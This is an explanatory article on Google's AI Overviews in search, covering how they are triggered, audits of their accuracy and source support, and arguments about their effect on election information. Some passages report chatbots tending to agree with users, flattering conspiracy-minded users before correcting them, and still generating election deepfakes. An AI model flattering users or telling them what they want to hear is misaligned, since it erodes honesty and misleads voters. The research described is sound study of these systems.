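# AI overviews at the top of search results: the case for and against, in elections and public information

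## What an AI overview is and when it appears

An AI overview is a machine-written summary that a search engine places on its ordinary results page, usually above the links, without the searcher asking for it. Google launched the best-known version, AI Overviews, in the United States in May 2024 and now offers it in most of the world. Baidu, the Chinese search engine, has a similar feature. People see these summaries when they look up football scores, drug doses or the rules for voting by post. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the summaries leave the public better or worse informed, and some of that disagreement comes from mixing up different products, kinds of error and samples of searches.

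### How Google makes one

When someone enters a query, Google's systems decide whether to show an overview. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes overviews as meant for queries where they add something to the ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes two more conditions from Google's documentation. The company wants high confidence in the quality of the response, and it holds overviews back on topics that are "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous". Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics, so outsiders can only infer the rule by sending many queries to the live system and recording the results, a method researchers call an audit.

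*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) put 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google in April 2025. Sometimes the code of the results page contained an overview, but the searcher would have seen only a banner saying that none was available, or nothing in its place. So it seems that Google sometimes decides whether to show an overview after its systems have already prepared one.

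The system needs pages to draw on before it can show an overview. A Google speaker, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, described the feature as a normal search with a few "fan-out" queries added. Search Engine Journal reports a fuller account from Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, who said the system splits a complex query into several narrower ones, runs them in parallel and combines the results. Someone who types "can I still vote if I moved last month" might set off separate searches on registration deadlines, changes of address and residency rules. These extra searches probably explain part of why Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

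A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, then writes the summary. Google uses a customised version of Gemini, its own family of models. Google stresses in its explainer that this model works with the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Computer scientists call the general approach retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the retrieved pages along with the question and writes its text from them, whereas a model working alone relies only on its training. This makes the model less likely to invent things, but it can still misreport a page or combine two true facts into a false one.

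An AI overview links to supporting pages. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight per overview, with a range from one to 32. On a desktop computer, Google highlights up to three sources to the right of the summary and keeps the rest behind a button, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). On a phone, there may be no visible source until the person taps "Show more".

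In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded where overviews appeared in real browsing and found more than 80% of them above every ordinary result. Agarwal and Sen also measured a fall in clicks on ordinary links, which came almost entirely from overviews in that top position.

### Snippets, AI Mode and chatbots

Google was answering questions at the top of the page well before 2024. The older box, the featured snippet, quotes a passage word for word from one web page and links to that page. A snippet can be wrong, but a reader who follows the link will find the same error there. An overview is new text that may combine eight pages into a sentence that appears on none of them, so unlike a snippet, it needs to be checked against its sources.

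AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search interface, which answers in prose and takes follow-up questions. People originally had to go to it deliberately, but Google announced in January 2026, in *Just ask anything*, that they could now ask a follow-up question directly from an overview and continue in AI Mode. On phones, the "Show more" button at the bottom of an overview also leads there. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concludes that overviews, AI Mode and traditional search are becoming one product. For now, they remain distinct enough that results from testing one can't be assumed to apply to another.

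For elections and public information, the most important difference between AI overviews and chatbots such as ChatGPT is that people choose to open a chatbot and have some idea that they are consulting an AI system. People who type a query into Google have made no such choice, and as Xu and colleagues point out, many may not realise that a machine wrote the answer they are reading. The two audiences differ, and may also differ in how they check what they read, so findings about how chatbot users behave do not automatically apply to people who read AI overviews.

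Limited evidence suggests that people care about the choice. Agarwal and Sen ran a two-week experiment with a browser extension that sent every Google search by one group of 295 participants to AI Mode. These participants dropped out at a much higher rate than the others. Some installed other extensions that add a short code to each search to make Google return a plain page of web links. Participants who got the ordinary results page, including overviews, did not leave in comparable numbers.

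### Accuracy, grounding and completeness

Suppose someone searches for the last day to register to vote. The overview gives 5 October, which is correct for that person's state. But the link beside the date leads to a county page about polling-place opening hours, which does not mention registration. The overview also leaves out the address of the registration office and a link to the official registration website.

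The overview is accurate, because accuracy means only that it correctly answers the question asked. It fails on grounding, which is whether the cited pages support what it says. It also fails on completeness, which is whether the person has what they need to act, because knowing the date is of limited use to someone who does not know where to register.

An overview can also be grounded and wrong, as this one would have been if it had faithfully copied a deadline from a page about the previous election. Grounding matters even when the answer is right. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to click through to the sources and look in more than one place. A voter who clicked through in the example would find nothing about the deadline and could not tell from the sources whether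 the date was correct or invented.

The distinction also matters for reading the research, since studies tend to measure one of these properties, while headline writers tend to call failures of any of them "errors". Xu and colleagues, for instance, measured grounding. They report that 11.0% of the claims in overviews lacked support in the cited pages, but some of those claims will have been true.

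### From opt-in trial to default

Google first showed the feature in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people had to sign up for. On 14 May 2024, it renamed the feature AI Overviews and turned it on for searchers in the United States, who no longer had to opt in. Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia followed in August 2024, and more than 100 countries had the feature by the end of October. By May 2025, it covered over 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages.

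The audience for AI overviews grew accordingly. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave the company's own figures of over 2.5 billion people a month for overviews and over a billion for AI Mode. Because overviews appear without being requested, the first figure presumably includes everyone who opened a page with one, whether or not they wanted it.

Google has repeatedly changed the model behind AI Overviews. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025 through a router, a program that sent only the most difficult questions to the new model, and made it the default for all overviews in January 2026. On 12 November 2026, Google brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). *Google Makes Gemini 4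 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new model became standard in AI Mode but, like Gemini 3 at first, handles only the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Two people searching on the same afternoon may therefore get summaries from different models. Accuracy scores also go out of date quickly. A test from the spring of 2025, for example, measured a product whose default model Google has since replaced.

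### How often overviews appear

The trigger rate is the share of searches for which an overview appears. Published rates for Google range from under 14% to 97%, mostly because researchers tested different searches.

Xu and colleagues have the lowest figure and the most detailed breakdown. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States, ran each one through an automated browser and noted whether an overview came up. It did for 7,583 of 55,393 queries, or 13.7%. Agarwal and Sen instead watched people search. Their extension logged 70,132 searches by 770 American users of desktop Chrome in January and February 2026, and about 42% of those searches triggered an overview. (For some participants the extension then hid it, which does not affect the count.)

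The share of searches that bring up an overview varies with the queries tested. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that overviews appeared for 57.0% of 500 titles of ordinary posts from the discussion site Reddit, typed into Google by hand on 2 April 2026. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Google produced an overview for 97.0% of 499 English queries and 97.6% of the Chinese ones. Baidu produced one for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones, so the language of a query can matter as much as its subject.

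| Source | What went into the search box | Share with an overview (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US queries | 13.7% |
| Agarwal and Sen | 70,132 searches by 770 US desktop users | about 42% |
| *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* | 500 Reddit post titles | 57.0% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 499 English queries | 97.0% |

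Whether an AI overview appears depends largely on the form of the query. Xu and colleagues classed a query as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "who", "how", "can" or "is". By that rule, "when is the voter registration deadline" is a question but "voter registration deadline" is not. Questions triggered overviews 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other queries. The rate was highest for questions that call for an explanation, at 84.3% for "how" and 73.4% for "why", while it was 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did".

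Length has an effect of its own, which shows up when the questions are set aside:

| Words in the query | All queries | Non-questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 33.9% | 18.5% |
| 6 or more | 58.1% | 38.7% |

Names probably explain the dip at two words, since sport supplied 51.4% of the sample and a trending sports query is often just the name of a player or a fixture. The general pattern also holds beyond trending topics. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* drew on the browsing of 900 American panellists in March 2025 and found that longer queries, questions and full sentences produced overviews more often.

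The 13.7% average is low partly because only 4,198 of the trending queries, about 8%, were questions, and the rate for other queries was low. But the shortage of questions cannot explain the whole gap from the 42% in real browsing. If the rates for questions and non-questions were the same in both samples, about 59% of searches by Agarwal and Sen's participants would have had to be questions, which is hard to believe of everyday searching. Sports queries aren't the main explanation either, since excluding them raises the rate among trending queries only to about 18%.

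Some of the remainder may arise because topics trend when something has just happened, and Google shows AI overviews less readily on some subjects, including "rapidly evolving" ones. The evidence for this is mixed, though, because the trigger rate rose to 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II Moon launch. The rate also varied by subject, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 3.5% for beauty and fashion (on only 142 queries), and was below average for politics. The automated browser ran every search from a single location in Virginia, with no search history. Agarwal and Sen had not yet broken their searches down by type in their April 2026 draft, so nobody can say how much each of these differences contributes.

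The 42% figure is the better guide to how often people see overviews, because it comes from searches people made for their own reasons. However, the participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid volunteers for research, and had to be regular users of Google on a desktop computer, so the figure leaves out phone searches and people who rarely search. Agarwal and Sen note that an earlier study by Aral and colleagues found 67%, and they attribute the difference to that study's curated list of queries. The trending sample is more useful for learning what triggers an overview. Based on that sample, Xu and colleagues suggest that inexperienced searchers may see more overviews, because they type whole questions where experienced searchers would type keywords. This is plausible, but they could not test it because a crawler entered all the queries in their data.

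All of these measurements predate the November 2026 change of model. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, reports Google's promise that Search will now cope better with typing mistakes and with several questions at once. If people respond with longer, more conversational queries, overviews will appear in a larger share of searches even if Google doesn't change its rules for showing them.

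## The arguments for and against

### The case against

Critics usually start with the size of the audience. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, so a system that is right nine times in ten can still make an enormous number of mistakes. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* warns that false information can confuse voters and keep them from taking part even when nobody meant to deceive them.

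Critics also object to where the overviews appear on the page. A list of ten links encourages people to compare at least the headlines, while a finished answer above it gives them a reason to stop. Bader thinks putting the AI answer first amounts to telling people to trust it. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the placement a "huge liability" for Google and thinks a separate tab would be slightly better. Google offers no way to turn AI Overviews off, according to *Google Search*, a risk assessment by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media.

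Overviews are written in smooth prose with links beside it, so they look as if an editor has checked them. Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School suggests that warning labels do little to correct this impression, because people who know that the system is right 90% of the time persuade themselves that their own question falls in the 90%. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a falsehood repeated by an AI tool gains a credibility that no social media post could give it.

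If so, the harm is probably greater for first-time voters, who have nothing to check a wrong deadline against. Someone who has voted in ten elections may notice the error. Common Sense Media (2026) points out that Google has a single version of Search for everyone under 18.

The last two objections concern the web as a whole. Overviews depend on pages that other people write, and many of those people earn their living from visits. According to Engadget's *Actually, AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, a Pew Research Center analysis from July 2025 painted an abysmal outlook for sites that rely on traffic. If a local newspaper closes, it will not cover the next council election, and the overview will have less to draw on. The other objection is that Google's AI decides who gets heard and who gets credit for an answer, as Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid* puts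 it.

### The case for

Defenders reply that critics are comparing overviews with perfection. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, argues in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that they should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. Similarly, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that voters who do their "own research" have often relied on social media and web searches, where they can find support for whatever they already want to believe.

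One argument for AI overviews is convenience. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in an interview covered by PPC Land that people leave many questions unasked because finding the answer looks too difficult or slow, and that AI makes this easier. Google (2024) reported that people with overviews were more satisfied with their results and asked longer, more complex questions. Convenience matters most for people who struggle with a page of links. Two plain sentences on how to replace a lost ballot, for example, may help someone who would have given up on the county's website.

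A summary can also contradict a rumour directly, whereas a list of links may lead back to it. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that AI chatbots sometimes assess the sources behind a claim and can find a debunking that exists only in Turkish. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, an extract from a New York Times report, mentions technologists who think overviews are reasonably accurate and have improved in recent months. Bader accepts that error rates can fall but thinks language models will always invent some things because of how they generate text.

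Google disputes the claims about lost visits. Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that Google still sends billions of clicks to the web every day and that people are searching more than ever. She also wrote that total clicks were "relatively stable" over a year, with slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where the person doesn't quickly come back (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*). Reid has since said that AI mostly removes visits in which someone grabs a fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

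Pixel Envy complains that Google never explains what "relatively stable" means, and Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* adds that the company does not share how many searches lead to a click. If, as Google says, searches are growing and clicks are not, a smaller share of searches must end in a visit. A stable total could also hide large losses for some kinds of site.

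### What would have to be true

Each argument rests on a factual premise that a study could check.

| Argument | Premise | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Against** | | |
| A small error rate means many errors | The errors fall on questions that people act on | An audit of real queries, weighted by how often people make them, with each error graded for harm |
| One answer replaces comparison | Without the overview, people would have looked at several sources | An experiment that hides overviews from a random half of participants and logs what everyone opens |
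| People did not choose it | People are less wary of an AI answer they did not ask for | An experiment that shows the same text unprompted to some people and on request to others |
| Fluent, cited prose looks checked | Confident wording and links raise trust even in wrong answers | An experiment that varies the wording and links but keeps the facts the same |
| Those least able to notice errors pay most | Less experienced searchers miss more errors and would have done better with links | An experiment that measures skill first, then compares the harm from overviews across groups |
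| Fewer visits weaken the sources | Sites that lose clicks publish less, or close | A study over several years of sites with high and low exposure to overviews |
| One company decides what is said | Overviews narrow the range of sources and views beyond what ranking already does | An audit that compares cited sources with ranked links on several search engines |
| **For** | | |
| The fair comparison is with links | People who rely on links end up with at least as many wrong answers | An experiment that gives people the same questions with or without overviews and scores their answers |
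| Unaided searching can mislead | Overviews do better on the same searches that go wrong | The same experiment, using recent false stories and people's own search terms |
| Plain answers help people who struggle | These people learn more, and don't merely feel more satisfied | A test of whether they can complete a task, such as registering to vote |
| Summaries can correct false claims | Overviews challenge false claims, including new ones, and readers believe the correction | An audit with misleading questions, then an experiment on belief |
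| Accuracy is rising | The gains extend to voting questions, and people do not check less as errors become rarer | The same questions repeated after each change of model, with a record of clicks on sources |

Some evidence suggests that people trust fluent prose even when it may not deserve it, though this evidence comes from trivia questions and chatbots. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap's group in which participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of a reply, but not the answer. Nearly 90% trusted the reply when the opening expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look the answer up when it expressed doubt.

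Citations also seem to be a poor guide to accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested six chatbots on election questions and found no clear link between how they cited sources and how accurate they were. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. The most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

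### How good is ordinary search?

Several of the premises depend on what people would have believed without an overview. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on this, from five experiments on Americans checking news stories online. In the first, 3,006 people rated popular articles less than 48 hours old while six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Participants randomly encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

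In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The researchers repeated the test with the same articles three to six months after publication, in case better information had appeared online by then, but the effect was about the same size. It was also similar for stories about COVID-19.

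The fifth experiment helps explain why. Aslett and colleagues required one group to use Google and recorded the top ten results through a browser extension. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall. Belief clearly rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign good or bad results.

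When participants pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% for other wordings. For a false story warning of an "engineered famine", searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Researchers call it a data void when hardly anyone uses a term except the people spreading the claim. Participants with lower digital literacy were more likely to search with the headline or address, so less experienced searchers may also get worse results from ordinary search.

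Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, although the gains for true stories from mainstream outlets were small or absent in most of the studies. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. That study is much smaller, and the subject alone can't explain the disagreement, since Aslett and colleagues also tested COVID-19 stories.

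Defenders are right that a page of links doesn't guarantee a correct belief, but an overview may not do better. Aslett and colleagues collected their data before Google launched AI Overviews, so their study did not test them. An overview written from the pages in a data void could repeat the same falsehood in better prose. NPR cites a working paper by Wack which found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. But Google's extra fan-out searches might get around the problem by rewording the query. Settling this would require testing overviews and pages of links on the same questions.

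NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tried a small version of that test in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The AI summaries on results pages failed to challenge the falsehoods more often than the ordinary links did, while the chatbots failed less often than the links.

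That result weakens the use of chatbot studies to defend overviews, but it doesn't measure Google's summaries alone, because it also covers those from Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google's summaries debunked the false story most of the time, while Bing's usually did not. NPR's scoring also favored the links, since a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A single good link near the bottom was enough for a page to pass, even if few people would have opened it. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links.

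### Can AI answers correct election falsehoods?

The most encouraging evidence on correction comes from *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, an August 2026 Brennan Center brief by Norden and six others. The researchers tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. They posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and fake ballots that arrive after the polls close, and kept pressing the chatbots. Norden had feared that the chatbots would give in, since they tend to agree with their users.

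Every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated challenges. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion before presenting the facts, an approach Norden thinks persuades people better than calling them foolish.

The details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Norden worries that such mistakes could undermine the correction, and that a chatbot with this record might send a voter to the wrong place. Many of the broken links were to pages that the federal government had taken down, so better writing by the chatbot would not have fixed them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots also could not identify AI-generated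 images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

The brief supports the idea that AI answers can correct false claims, but only for chatbots and mostly for familiar claims. There are years of fact-checks on rigged voting machines but none on a rumour that started this morning. Norden expects new rumours to follow the old themes, which would help, but accepts that false claims about particular candidates or races are a different problem. An overview also gives only one answer, whereas the Brennan researchers kept arguing with the chatbots. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) could show how much that difference matters, because it presents AI-written material against election rumours either as an article or as a conversation with a chatbot. Adding a search overview as a third format would test the claim that defenders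 of overviews make.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

In May 2024, Google defended the feature after people shared screenshots of absurd overviews. Search Engine Land reports that the company claimed overviews were as accurate as featured snippets in its internal tests, and that only one in seven million unique queries led to a violation of its content policies. The second claim is weak evidence of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy. The Decoder reports that Google also called some errors inevitable with billions of searches a day, and objects that the company can always dismiss criticism as a few isolated cases.

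Both sides are often describing the same fact. Suppose 10 million people look up a registration deadline and the overview leaves 5% of them with the wrong date. Defenders can say that it was 95% accurate, and critics can say that it misled half a million people. Neither number shows whether the overview did any good. For that, one has to know how many would have got the date wrong from the links:

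net change in people misled = number of searchers × (error rate with the overview − error rate with links alone)

The overview spared 300,000 people a mistake if 8% would have gone wrong with links alone, but it misled 300,000 more if only 2% would have. The 91% that overviews scored on general questions in February 2026 can't be used to work out either error rate, since it measures the accuracy of the answers and not what people believed after reading them. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but in an election, a wrong date shown to everyone in one county could matter more than the same number of mistakes scattered across the country.

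The gap can widen further when critics and defenders count different things as failures in the same answers. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots in the Forum AI study failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" in 90% of their election answers, and that nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

Another problem for voters is that an accurate answer can still be incomplete. CDT (2024), a digital rights group in Washington, asked chatbots about voting with a disability and found that the answers left out crucial caveats about when polling places would be fully accessible. AI Democracy Projects (2024) had election officials and other experts judge chatbot answers for completeness as well as accuracy.

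Google responds that overviews include links for people who want to learn more. That defence works only if people follow the links, and critics object to putting the summary at the top of the page because they think most people won't. But ordinary search also depends on people following links, since a voter looking for a deadline has to choose the official site from a list and then find the date on it.

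## How often overviews are right on general questions

The best-known accuracy figure for Google's AI Overviews, 91%, comes from a test by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. The New York Times asked for the test and published the results in April 2026. Oumi described the method in its own post, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times report.

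### How Oumi tested AI Overviews

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI wrote to test language models. Examples in the Times include when Bob Marley's home became a museum and what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame.

Oumi's software typed each question into Google through an automated browser. When an overview appeared, the software expanded it, took a screenshot, converted the image to text and collected the cited passages. When none appeared, it waited a minute and tried again. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each answer with the answer key, and Oumi's own AI model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

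Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the hardest questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. In February, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi gives no matching figure for October, but the other percentages imply about 54% (85% × 63%).

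Accuracy was judged only on the answer to the question, while support was judged on everything in the overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at which the baseball pitcher Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. The 91% counted as accurate can therefore include overviews with other errors. An overview with one unsupported sentence counted as not fully supported, even if that sentence was true and unimportant.

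Oumi was surprised that support got worse, and suggests that models that reason at length before answering may also invent more. Longer overviews from Gemini 3 could also explain the decline, since each extra sentence might lack support, but Oumi does not report their length.

The errors had different causes. Google dated the Marley museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and its three links led to a Facebook page without the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Better sources might have prevented that mistake. In the other case, Google linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but still wrote that there was no record of his induction.

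### Objections to the test

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". One complaint is that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, so a correct overview could be marked wrong. Google prefers a set it built, which uses about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. That limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because only 9% of answers fail, and three points would be a third of those failures.

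Google also says that the questions don't reflect what people search for, and it has a stronger case here. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI kept only questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had failed in a first round. Everyday questions are probably easier. But each SimpleQA question has one settled answer that is the same everywhere, which makes it easier in that respect than a question about where to vote or whether a deadline has moved.

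Some people who commented on the Times report objected that Oumi had one AI system grade another. Oumi answers that researchers everywhere, including Google's, use models as judges, and that its staff checked the judges by hand. In the small example it gives, of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Since one overview in 25 would be 4%, Oumi must have been counting individual claims, but it doesn't say how many. Oumi also dropped any overview whose citations did not all point to a specific passage that the software could find, and it doesn't say how many of the 4,326 searches produced an overview it could score.

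Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. Its post advertises HallOumi and offers readers free credits on the platform Oumi sells. HallOumi++ was not public at the time of the post, so outsiders could not rerun the support check. Oumi put "50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy" in its headline, although the figure would be 61% by its own definition of trustworthy, which is correct and fully supported. None of this makes the results wrong, and the accuracy score depends less on Oumi's product than the support score does, because another company's model graded the answers against a public answer key.

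Google's own testing makes the 91% accuracy figure look plausible. The Times reports that Google found Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time on its own. Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. If the two tests are comparable, searching first removes about two-thirds of the errors.

A more basic limitation is that Oumi tested only the overviews. As The Decoder points out, nobody checked whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results.

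### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported each claim in the overviews from their trending searches. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single factual statements, about 13 on average. It then compared each statement with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the study | Share of claims |
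|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
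| Omitted | No page mentions it | The ticket site AXS sells Coachella tickets | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as support, which leaves 11.0% of claims unsupported. Cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of all claims and did not address the other 7.0%. The contradictions are more worrying because Google made the claim while citing a page with different information. Someone who reads only the overview cannot see the conflict.

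Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked the model's output. In 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts, so about one fact in six was never checked. The students also reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with all but two, which they found too generous. This is a better check than Oumi's, though 20 verdicts per label is still few.

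The 11.0% is probably too high for other reasons. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so a claim that came from one of them would look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Pages can also change before the crawler reaches them, so an overview that correctly gave the noon temperature could look unsupported if the weather site had since updated it. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather queries, counted as supported.

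Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, and politics, at 93.7%. Google may be stricter on these subjects, or its overviews may have more well-written pages to draw on. But the sample contained only 74 overviews on health and 162 on politics.

Overviews also change between searches. Xu and colleagues compared successive searches for the same query on different days. When both searches produced an overview, the wording was identical in 0.06% of cases and the list of links in 0.24%. A test therefore captures a sample of what Google might have shown, and two people who search a day apart may see different claims and sources.

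### Why the two tests disagree

Oumi found that cited sources supported only 67% of claims. The unsupported share, 33%, is three times what Xu and colleagues found. One reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues used topics that many recent articles cover, such as an Oscar winner or a basketball fixture, while Oumi asked about facts that few pages mention, such as the founding date of a small museum.

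Oumi also gave its judge less text than Xu and colleagues did. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi checked claims only against those passages and the page's title and URL, whereas Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Suppose an overview gives a registration deadline and the registration office's address, and links to the sentence with the deadline. If the address is further down the same page, Oumi would count it as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Oumi concedes that Gemini may have used more text than the passages it cites. The whole page is the fairer standard for a voter who is willing to scroll.

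The judge itself may have been too strict. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used the public version of HallOumi to audit overviews on health questions and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. HallOumi recognised 76.1% of the statements that the humans thought were supported and 90.9% of those they thought were not. A standard formula corrects for such errors:

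true share supported = (measured share + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1)

If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, Oumi's 67% would become about 86%, close to the 89.0% that Xu and colleagues found. This estimate is rough because HallOumi++ is a newer model, Oumi's own check found far fewer mistakes, and the rates are based on only 100 statements.

| Test | Questions | What the judge compared claims with | Share supported |
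|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | SimpleQA | Cited passages | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every cited page | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Full text of the pages linked to that statement | 56.7% of cited statements, after correction |

The gap between the first two tests narrows to about two percentage points for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found full support for 41.9% of overviews, and Oumi found it for 44% of correct overviews. The overviews in Oumi's test may have been shorter, with fewer claims to check, or their unsupported claims may have been concentrated in fewer overviews. Both tests suggest that more than half of overviews contain something a reader could not confirm from the material the researchers checked.

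No one can know how much of the gap comes from the questions, the passages or the judge until someone runs both methods on the same overviews. The rise from 37% to 56% is harder to dismiss because Oumi used the same method both times.

### How good are the sources?

An overview can still be wrong when the page it cites supports its claim, because the page itself may be unreliable. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the sources of overviews with those of ordinary results, using 2.8 million results collected in 2024 and 2025 and ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They also linked to fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

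These differences are statistically significant, but with so many results even a tiny difference would be. The ratings covered only 18.7% of the sites cited in overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, so the comparison left out most sites. Aral and colleagues also merged medium and low credibility into one category called "low".

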